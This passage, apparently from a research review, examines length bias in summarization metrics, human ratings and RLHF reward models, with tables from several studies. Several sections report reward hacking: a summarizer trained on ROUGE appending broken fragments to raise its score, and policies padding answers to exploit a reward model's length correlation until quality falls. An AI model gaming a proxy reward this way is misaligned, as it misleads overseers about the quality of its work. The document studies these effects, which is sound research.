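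The F1 formula explains this. If we treat the averages as a single summary with a 53-word reference, about a fifth of the extra random words matched, while only an eighth to a seventh had to match for F1 to rise.

Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same average length. A normalised score of 1.40 means that the system did 40% better than random selection. They couldn't divide F1 by the number of words, because F1 doesn't change linearly with length. They also decided against a penalty like BLEU's, which would have treated the reference's length as ideal. The table gives seven of the 16 systems.

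| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 at that length | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive system, sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| Same system, sentences left whole | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Pointer-generator trained to avoid repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
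| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| Bottom-up summarizer | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |

The most striking rows are the first two, which show the same system with and without compression. It selects whole sentences from the article, and the second version then compresses them to about half the length. Compression lowered raw F1 by nearly five points, but after normalisation the compressed version was ahead and ranked third of the 16. By the same rough arithmetic, about 26% of the words removed had matched the reference, compared with 40% of those kept. Compression had removed the less useful words, as intended, but 26% was still above the 18% needed for extra words to raise F1, so removing them lowered the score.

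Normalisation also changed a common negative result. Many neural summarizers had failed to beat a simple baseline, the first three sentences of the article. That baseline was the longest of the 16, and after normalisation the pointer-generator that avoids repetition overtook it. Some conclusions did not change, however. The bottom-up summarizer beat the baseline on both scores with 30 fewer words, even though Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, had pushed it towards longer output with a minimum length and the length normalisation from Google's translation system.

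The correction may favour short summaries too much. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short summary can more easily beat random sentences of the same length by a wide margin than a long one can. In the table, TextRank's normalised score was seven points lower with the longer limit. Perhaps the shorter version is better, since TextRank picks its best sentences first. But a ratio to a random baseline would also tend to favour the shorter version, and the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

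Replacing word overlap with a comparison of meaning didn't remove the problem either. Sun and colleagues represented summaries and references as vectors in five ways and measured how similar they were. For summaries made of the article's opening sentences, all five methods gave higher similarity as length increased, up to about 100 words.

F1 also favoured longer output in headline generation, where it had looked safe. Schumann and colleagues used the first n words of each source sentence as its headline. F1 peaked at about 18 words, where it was 4.2 points higher than at eight, the average length of the references. By then, competing systems' average output lengths ranged from 9 to 15 words. Schumann and colleagues proposed that researchers report average lengths and compare only systems in the same length bracket, which is close to the old DUC rule. Their own method takes the number of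 words as a fixed input.

### Separating length from quality across 14 scores

In all of these experiments, a longer summary may also have been a better one. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tried to separate length from quality. They applied 14 automatic scores to summaries that three neural models had written of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. To control for the lengths of the article and the reference, they sorted the examples into 100 groups by those lengths, then compared longer and shorter summaries within each group. Most of the scores rose with the length of the summary.

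As a control, they shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for a different article. A long summary of the wrong article is no better than a short one, so any remaining rise in score comes from length. The table shows the average change in score, out of 100, when a summary's length rises by ten percentiles.

| Score | News | News, shuffled | Guides | Guides, shuffled | Reddit | Reddit, shuffled |
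|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +0.46 | +1.43 | +0.86 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +1.10 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| BERTScore | +0.27 | −0.42 | +0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

After shuffling, at least 60% of the rise remained for ROUGE-1 but almost none for ROUGE-2 on news, presumably because two unrelated texts share many single words but few word pairs. This control may not show the size of the bias among good summaries, because unrelated summaries have low scores and extra words raise F1 most easily when it is low.

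Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore fell as summaries grew longer on shuffled data. It uses vectors from a neural network to match words by how similar their meanings are. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that the score fell because the meaning of a longer text becomes diluted.

To correct for length, Guo and Vosoughi then fitted a Bayesian network for each of the 14 scores. The network models how probable each value of the score is, given the three lengths and the system that wrote the summary. It predicts the score at the summary's actual length and at the reference's length. If it predicts 0.40 at the actual length and 0.36 at the reference's length, which is 10% lower, removing the whole difference would lower the summary's score by 10%. But some of the difference reflects real quality, so they multiply it by an adjustable factor α. With α at 1/4, their best setting, the score drops by 2.5%.

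To test this, they ranked 14 summarizers by each score and compared the order with human ratings of coherence on 100 articles. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones), rose by 0.1 on average. It rose from 0.30 to 0.61 for METEOR and from 0.19 to 0.36 for ROUGE-2, but fell from 0.36 to 0.30 for ROUGE-1, which has the clearest length bias of the three scores in the table. It stayed at 0.12 for ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words shared by the summary and the reference. The random-sentence method of Sun and colleagues lowered agreement for five of the 14 scores.

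These gains are smaller than they sound, because fourteen systems form 91 pairs and a rise of 0.1 means that about five more pairs are in the right order. Guo and Vosoughi also chose α on the same data they used to measure the gains. Coherence is an odd criterion for judging ROUGE, which is supposed to measure coverage. Their method also treats the reference's length as neutral, the assumption that Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid.

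### ROUGE as a training reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE as a training reward on the CNN/Daily Mail data several years before developers trained chatbots with reward models. Their summarizer first learned in the usual way, by predicting the next word of human-written summaries. In reinforcement learning, it then wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling words according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two and less probable if it was the lower.

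ROUGE improved a good deal, but the summaries got worse. Five raters scored each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The most common fault was a series of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a Formula One report began well but ended in fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps", followed by single words punctuated as sentences. It had a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 41.6 for the more readable summary by the model trained only on next-word prediction. The formula for the F1 score suggests why the fragments helped. At a score of about 40, adding a fragment raises the score if more than one word in five matches the reference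 summary, and the reward does not depend on grammar. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Paulus and colleagues don't give the average length of each model's summaries, so it is unclear how much of the three-point gain in ROUGE-1 came from length. The drop in relevance at least shows that the extra matches didn't improve coverage in the raters' judgment.

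Their fix was to train on both objectives, adding the ROUGE reward to the original next-word prediction. The prediction objective keeps the model close to text that a person might write, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The combined model kept just over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the best ratings for both readability and relevance. It also did well under the older rules. On a set of New York Times articles, with every summary cut to the length of its reference and scored by recall, it reached 42.9, against 42.2 for an earlier extractive system.

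### Length in recent summarization research

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 know about the problem but have no common rule for handling it. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that ROUGE recall may not penalise overly long summaries. Some comparisons just report the lengths. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) lists average output lengths beside those of the references. The reference averages range from 22 words for chat dialogues to 220 for scientific papers, and most of the models wrote longer summaries than the references.

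Others control the length in advance. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language model judges, kept only articles whose human-written summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100 words. This removed about 86% of the articles, leaving 286 of 2,000 in one dataset and 276 of 2,000 in the other. Asking for a length doesn't guarantee it. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), summaries written under a 100-word limit ranged from 1 to 904 words, though the larger models in one family kept close to the limit.

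Researchers who train or tune a system to maximize ROUGE now often add a separate term for length. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) combines a ROUGE reward with a length penalty to train a summarizer of long illustrated documents. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) treats brevity as a second goal beside ROUGE, giving a summary 1 if it is below a lower length limit, 0 if it is above an upper limit, and a score that falls linearly between the two. *SCURank* (2026), a method for ranking candidate summaries by the information they contain, looks for the scoring formula whose ranks correlate least with word count. That could overcorrect, since a longer candidate may rank higher because it contains more information.

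Two other proposals define quality partly by length. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) uses a language model to judge how complete a summary is for its target length, which revives the idea behind the DUC limits. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compares the summary with the source text, so it needs no reference summary, and it rewards conciseness.

Without an agreed rule, the best summary length depends on which score is used. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of different lengths by current language models. BERTScore and a measure of factual consistency with the source were both highest at 50 tokens. ROUGE-1 F1 peaked at 100 tokens, while ratings by a language model judge kept rising and were highest at 150.

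## Human ratings of summaries and the first summarizers trained on them

Researchers check scores such as ROUGE against human ratings, which only helps if length affects the ratings less than the scores. After showing that ROUGE F1 rose with summary length, Sun and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether human ratings also rose with length. They paid crowd workers to rate six systems' summaries of each of 60 news articles, scoring every summary from 1 to 7 on six qualities. These included how informative it was, how well it could replace the article, how efficiently it made its point (the verbosity rating) and how free it was of unnecessary content.

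Average informativeness and average length had a correlation of 0.96. The shortest summaries averaged 31 words and an informativeness rating of 2.96, and the longest averaged 79 words and 3.36. None of the other five ratings correlated significantly with length, but with only six systems a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Sun and colleagues included the questions about verbosity and unnecessary content because they expected them to favour short summaries, but longer summaries tended to get better ratings on both.

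The systems with longer summaries may also have been better at choosing content, so a second experiment varied the length of summaries from a single method. The method took an article's opening sentences and cut them at four length limits. Workers rated these summaries beside a reference summary, which they could assume covered all the key points.

| Word limit | Average words | Informativeness | Verbosity (higher means less wordy) |
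|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness rose by more than a point, while verbosity showed no clear trend. The workers may have been right about informativeness, since each longer summary begins with the same sentences as the shorter one and then adds more, so it can't contain less information. But using such ratings to compare systems that write different amounts is a problem, because a system then gets credit for its length as well as for its choice of content.

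Sun and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each system's ratings by the informativeness of opening sentences of the same length. This nearly reversed the systems' ranking on informativeness. The system with the shortest summaries moved from last place to first, and the one with the longest fell from first to fifth. The new ranking deserves little weight because the shortest summaries were shorter than any in the second experiment, so their divisor had to be extrapolated. The size of the correction also depends on the rating scale starting at 1.

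### Four ways of rating the same summaries

Asking people smaller questions can make ratings less subjective. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split each reference summary into *atomic content units*, short statements that each contain one fact. For example, the reference "A flood closed the main bridge in Leeds on Monday" might be split into "a flood closed a bridge", "the bridge is in Leeds", "it is the main bridge" and "it closed on Monday". The researchers wrote the units, and crowd workers decided whether each one was present in a system's summary. A summary with three of the four units scores 0.75. Workers agreed with each other much more often on these questions than on overall ratings.

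This score measures recall, so a summary can raise it by including more. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated a version with a penalty for length:

normalised score = score × exp(min(0, (1 − c/r)/α))

Here c is the number of words in the summary, r is the number in the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works like BLEU's brevity penalty in reverse, lowering the score only when the summary is longer than the reference. They chose α so that the score no longer correlated with length.

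The penalty greatly changes some comparisons. On the CNN/Daily Mail articles, the GSum system included 44.5% of the facts and GLOBAL included 36.4%, but GSum's summaries were 40% longer. After normalisation, the scores were 34.9 and 34.1. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were also nearly the same, at 45.5 and 45.2, so ROUGE alone would not reveal that GSum covered more facts and GLOBAL was more concise.

Liu and colleagues then compared four ways of collecting human judgements on 100 of these articles, each summarized by 12 systems. In the first, raters saw only the summaries and scored them from 1 to 5. In the second, they also had the article, and in the third, they judged how similar each summary was to the reference. The fourth was the normalised fact score. For each method, the table shows how the systems' average scores correlated with the average length of their summaries and with the ratings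 from people who had the article.

| What the judgement was based on | Correlation with length | Correlation with ratings based on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Summary and article | 0.88 | – |
| Summary and reference | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| Matched facts, with length penalty | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The correlation of 0.93 is the most worrying number here, because raters who hadn't seen the article couldn't tell what a summary left out, yet they ordered the systems almost exactly as raters with the article did. Four people rated about 20 examples both with and without the article. Their ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's ratings of the same summaries with the article. They seem to have relied a good deal on general tastes that had little to do with the article.

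Both reference-based methods treat the reference's length as the right one, so the negative correlations don't show that they are neutral about length. All 12 systems wrote more than the references, which averaged 55 words, so judging similarity to the reference would tend to favour the systems that wrote less. The fact score has a penalty that its designers tuned to cancel the effect of length.

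Length doesn't explain all of the raters' preferences either. In another comparison, summaries by GPT-3 and by BART, an older and smaller model, both averaged 69.5 words. Raters who saw the article scored GPT-3's summaries 3.76 and BART's 3.52, and raters who didn't see it also preferred GPT-3's. But GPT-3's summaries included only 27% of the reference's facts, compared with 37% for BART's. The human-written references came last in both sets of ratings.

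Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report length as a separate quality. Some users want a short summary and others want a full one, and a single rating doesn't show which a system provides. They also warn that language models trained on human feedback may learn the raters' general tastes instead of how to summarize.

### Ratings become a training signal

OpenAI researchers had already begun to train summarizers on human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four summaries, fitted a reward model to 60,000 of these choices, and trained a version of GPT-2 to score higher under this reward model. Before showing summaries to raters, they cut them at a line break between 55 and 75 tokens, and they gave a fixed low reward to any summary without a break in that range. The model's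 own summaries could therefore vary only slightly in length, and the researchers report no effect of length.

Ziegler and colleagues did find a related problem with copying. Their trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the source's opening sentences to the references even more often, at 97% and 89%. Ziegler and colleagues had asked raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. They suspect that some raters looked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. Length may also have contributed to these wins, since they mention no length limit for the references.

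The follow-up a year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used an early version of the RLHF procedure that developers later used for chatbots. Its references were short summaries marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) that Reddit users had added to their own posts. The researchers first trained language models to imitate these summaries. They then collected preference pairs from raters, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used it to train the policy. Raters compared new summaries from the trained policies, and the cycle repeated, producing about 65,000 pairs in total.

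The researchers supervised the raters much more closely this time, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

Stiennon and colleagues expected length to be a problem, so they kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Like the old DUC rules, this definition gives a summarizer little reason to leave space unused. The rating instructions asked for summaries that were "short and to-the-point", but this was fifth of six qualities listed in order of importance.

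The trained policies wrote summaries near the upper end of the permitted range, which was about twice the length of the reference. The effect of training is easier to see on news articles, which the same models summarized without further training. After training on human feedback, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote summaries averaging 175 characters. That was 38% longer than the average of 127 for a model of the same size that had only imitated the references.

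### Estimating the preference at equal length

Raters preferred the summaries of the smaller policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the references 61% of the time. An imitation model ten times its size managed only 43%. To find out how much of this success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It has one term for each system and one for length, and can be written as

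log odds that A is preferred to B = q(A) − q(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

where q stands for a system's quality apart from length and b for the effect of length. When the two summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the length term disappears. What remains is the estimated preference at equal length.

Suppose b is 1 and a system would win 65% of comparisons at equal length, which is a log odds of 0.62. If its summaries are 25% longer than the references, the length term adds log 1.25, or 0.22. The total of 0.84 corresponds to a win rate of 70%.

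The real results were close to this made-up example. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the policies' summaries to the references by about five percentage points, and the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. Its win rate before the adjustment was therefore about 70%, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of its lead over an even split. Length explained more of the benefit of human feedback, about a third of the gap between the larger policy and the imitation model of the same size.

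This estimate is more trustworthy than many later ones because the 24-to-48-token limit ensured that the systems' lengths overlapped, which Stiennon and colleagues give as a reason for the limit. They also compared summaries length by length, and the larger policy still beat the imitation model and the references. However, the regression assumes that a given length ratio has the same effect for every system and every post. Like matching on length, it also removes any gain from including more of a post's important content.

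### Useful content or a shortcut

Raters might prefer a longer summary because it contains more information, or because length is easy to notice when two summaries are hard to compare. Either cause would produce the correlations above, but the two would need different remedies.

Stiennon and colleagues found some of the best evidence that content matters while investigating a surprising result on news articles. Raters gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the human-written reference summary 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression predicted that cutting them to the reference's length would lower their rating to 5.68. By this estimate, length accounted for about four fifths of the gap.

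The researchers then read the 20 cases out of 143 in which raters had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. Excluding these 20 would have raised the references' relative score by about half a point. So the gap that looked like length bias in the regression came largely from real faults in the references, which the raters had noticed.

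When raters scored separate qualities, the policies trained on feedback beat the imitation models on accuracy, coherence and coverage. Coverage improved most, as one would expect if the policies used their extra tokens to include more of the post.

Length also predicts individual choices poorly. When both summaries came from the same model, which removes differences between systems, raters chose the longer one only 54% to 57% of the time. This understates the effect of large differences in length, because summaries by one model often differ by only a few tokens. A slight preference for length can still help explain the correlation of 0.88 that Liu and colleagues found between length and ratings, because they averaged each system's ratings over 100 articles. Averaging cancels out most of the other reasons for liking a summary, which makes even a slight preference for length easy to detect.

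Recent studies have tested raters more directly by changing the length of the text. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) describes a system in which several language model agents write and check summaries of long documents. Five PhD students compared its summaries of 20 research papers with those of two OpenAI models, and preferred the new system to GPT-4o in 88% of comparisons and to o3 in 82%. After the researchers had the system's summaries rephrased to be shorter, these figures fell to 65% and 60%, so it lost between 60% and 70% of its lead over an even split. But shortening a summary can also remove useful information, so some of the drop may have occurred because the summaries were worse.

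Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model write documents such as deal checklists and analyses of court filings at three levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers which document in each pair they preferred. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. For 300 pairs, the researchers kept the better document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the better one, by about as much as it had been shorter before. When the same lawyers judged the new pairs, the share who preferred the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

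If being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, its win rate at equal length is the average of the two figures, 57.0%. About two thirds of its original lead is then associated with length. That share is uncertain, since only 12 lawyers took part in the follow-up, and the rewritten documents may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words. Yang and colleagues avoid calling the whole effect length bias. Still, the lawyers may have responded mainly to which document was longer. In the original pairs, the better document won 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If lawyers were rewarding the extra content, one might expect more of it to have a larger effect.

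In both studies, length accounted for more of the lead than the quarter that Stiennon and colleagues estimated. Their strict token limit is a likely reason, although the tasks and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

Raters can still prefer the shorter text when it is better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with summaries by five language models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts included novels, research papers and European laws. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, even though the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources on all five datasets. The workers also rated them higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. A strong preference for length would have produced the opposite result, though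 a weaker one could have reduced the human lead.

This reverses the 2022 finding that raters liked human-written references least. The references are probably part of the reason, because the CNN/Daily Mail ones often lack a key point. The raters also differed. In the 2026 study, candidates first had to rate summaries of 20 sources much as experts had, and only 167 of 787 passed. Those who passed scored four qualities before ranking the summaries, which may have made them think about content. Even with these raters, the human summaries, though shorter, won on conciseness only 49% of the time on a subset of 120 sources. Like the verbosity ratings in 2019, the conciseness ratings were a poor measure of length.

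### The reward model's preference was stronger

A policy learns from the reward model's scores, so a bias in those scores matters even if the raters had good reasons for their choices. Stiennon and colleagues tested for such a bias by asking people to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other raters then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The table shows how often these raters and the larger reward model preferred the edited version.

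| Effect of the edit | Human raters | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shorter edits, 76.4% and 62.6%.) People also accepted fewer of the shorter edits, perhaps because the longer ones were bigger improvements. But the reward model matched people on longer edits and fell about ten points behind them on shorter ones, so it had a bias towards length that the raters' judgements don't account for.

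Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, weak enough for training to amplify even a slight preference of this kind. They also used an even weaker penalty to train some policies against an earlier reward model. Human preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted it would keep rising. The researchers describe the most heavily trained policy's summaries as clearly long and of low quality.

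## Reward models trained on human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues capped their summaries at 48 tokens, which limited the harm their reward model's preference for longer text could do. Chatbot answers usually have no such cap. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF on such answers came only from a change in length, then searched the training process for the source of the preference.

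The study used three sets of preference pairs, labeled in very different ways. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and human raters chose between them. Stack has 100,000 pairs from technical question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the prompt for one steered it towards a worse reply.

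For each dataset, the researchers fitted a reward model and used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time. The reward model and the policy both started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Training increased the average length of the WebGPT policy's answers from 100 tokens to 230. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the policy initially gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. After training, it wrote a long paragraph about discomfort, safety, personal choice and medication, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort. But the extra length wasn't always padding. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the policy initially picked paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly picked iron and aluminium nails and explained at length why the other options were wrong.

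### How much of the reward gain came from length

To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues averaged the reward gains within the 20-token length buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average estimates how much the reward would have risen if the policy's answers had stayed the same length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
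| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from moving to longer answers. Only 2% came from other changes, though that figure is unreliable because so few length buckets held answers from both policies. In the run with the stronger KL penalty, the share from other changes was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

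Stack appears less affected by length bias, but its starting policy already wrote answers close to the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by writing more. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to learn from besides length.

### A reward that measured only length

If length explains most of the reward, a reward model may be unnecessary. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing it with a formula:

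reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. For WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens gets 1, regardless of its content. PPO then ran as before, including the KL penalty.

A panel of prompted OpenAI models compared the resulting answers with those of the starting policy on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets. The last column is for a method that involves no training, which samples eight answers from the starting policy and keeps the longest.

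| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the learned and length-only rewards are indistinguishable on all three datasets. The length-only reward used no human comparisons, while the WebGPT reward model was trained on about 18,000.

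Language model judges do have length biases, but a preference for long answers alone doesn't explain the panel's choices in the table well. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers and did much worse, so training on length must have changed something else too. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from the length-only runs, the answers grew to 167 and 163 tokens on these two datasets while the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%. They suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, which the starting policy would rarely write, and so pushes the policy to fill the space with description.

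The experiment shows that these policies learned nothing from the reward models that the panel could detect beyond what they learned from a length target, which is a poor result for a procedure meant to convey human preferences. The experiment doesn't prove that longer answers are better, or even that the panel thought they were.

### Where the preference came from

PPO was an obvious possible cause of longer output, which earlier researchers had mostly dismissed as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: tripling the KL penalty, dropping answers above a length threshold, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and rescaling the reward by its running average and spread.

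Several of these changes shortened the output considerably. On WebGPT, answers fell to 120 tokens with the stronger KL penalty, 127 with long answers dropped, and 128 with rescaling. The panel preferred these answers to standard PPO's between 45% and 49% of the time, so it judged them only slightly worse. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward never rose, as if the policy could raise it only by writing longer answers. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than before training, and length accounted for a similar share of the remaining reward.

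To test whether the reward models were responsible for the length bias, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between reward and length within each set. They also counted how often the longer answer in a preference pair was preferred, and retrained the reward models on altered data.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
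| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy with mismatched answers added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with mismatched answers added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The WebGPT labels lean least towards long answers, yet the WebGPT reward model has the strongest correlation with length, so the raters' preference can't be the whole explanation. The model's low accuracy may also contribute. Always picking the longer answer would agree with the WebGPT raters 55.7% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did only about six percentage points better.

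Balancing means discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer is preferred exactly half the time. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell to barely above chance. The smaller dataset may explain part of the drop, but without length the model seems to have found almost nothing useful in the labels. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Balancing isn't enough if the model relies on another feature that correlates with length.

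The only clear success was on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 at the start of training, and the panel preferred its answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. The balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the original, so accuracy on held-out preference labels was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy.

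The mismatched answers gave the reward model an easier distinction to learn. Each pair sets the worse answer to one prompt against a good answer to a different prompt and marks the on-topic answer as preferred. Using these pairs reduced the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but it didn't reliably shorten the policies' answers. The WebGPT policy's answers fell to 139 tokens, Stack's stayed at 256, and RLCD's rose to 112, from 94 with standard PPO.

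### A few easy pairs

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data to see how the preference for length developed. For every pair of answers, they recorded the preferred answer's score minus the other's. A large positive difference means that the model's ranking matches the label with high confidence, and a large negative one means that it contradicts the label with high confidence.

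For most pairs the difference stayed near zero throughout, and the model was learning little from them. When the researchers grouped the pairs by average difference, the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily from the most negative group to the most positive. The easy pairs were mostly ones in which the longer answer was preferred. The model's most confident mistakes were overwhelmingly pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred but the model scored the longer one higher.

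They suggest that when most labels are too noisy or subtle to learn from, a small set of pairs that length does explain determines what the model learns. This would account for WebGPT having the highest correlation, since its labels are hard to predict. The follow-up test gives only mixed support. They retrained on the roughly half of the pairs on which the model had low confidence. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets.

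Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion, but length bias did depend on what the labels measured. Refusals are short and rarely harmful, and a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3. PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers.

### How selection amplifies a correlation

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Because the method changes no weights, its effect on length is easy to calculate.

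Suppose that, across answers to one prompt, reward and length follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.72, and length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's reward is 1.42 standard deviations above average. Its expected length is above average by 0.72 times as many standard deviations:

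0.72 × 1.42 × 50 ≈ 51 tokens

Nobody asked for longer answers, and the reward model may never have been given a word count. Yet if a typical answer has 100 tokens, one round of using the reward model to choose among eight answers raises the typical length to 150 tokens.

The 50-token figure can be checked against the results of keeping the longest of eight answers. On WebGPT, this added 41 tokens. Under the same assumptions, that equals 1.42 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 29 tokens. Choosing by reward would then add 0.72 × 41, or about 30 tokens. The same calculation gives 25 tokens for Stack and 39 for RLCD. These figures are rough because real lengths aren't normally distributed.

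PPO added 130 tokens on WebGPT, far more than selection could. The highest of 1,000 draws is only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so even best-of-1,000 would add just 68 tokens. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling because it changes the distribution it samples from. Once the average answer is longer, the next round selects among longer answers. In the normal model, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty writes answers that are longer on average by

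correlation × (standard deviation of length) × (standard deviation of reward) / β

where β is again the strength of the penalty. Halving β doubles the extra length. The model stops being realistic well before answers become absurdly long, but it shows why a weak penalty and a high correlation make a bad combination.

### When optimising the reward makes answers worse

Extra length would matter less if quality kept rising with the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when quality stops rising. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller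 models.

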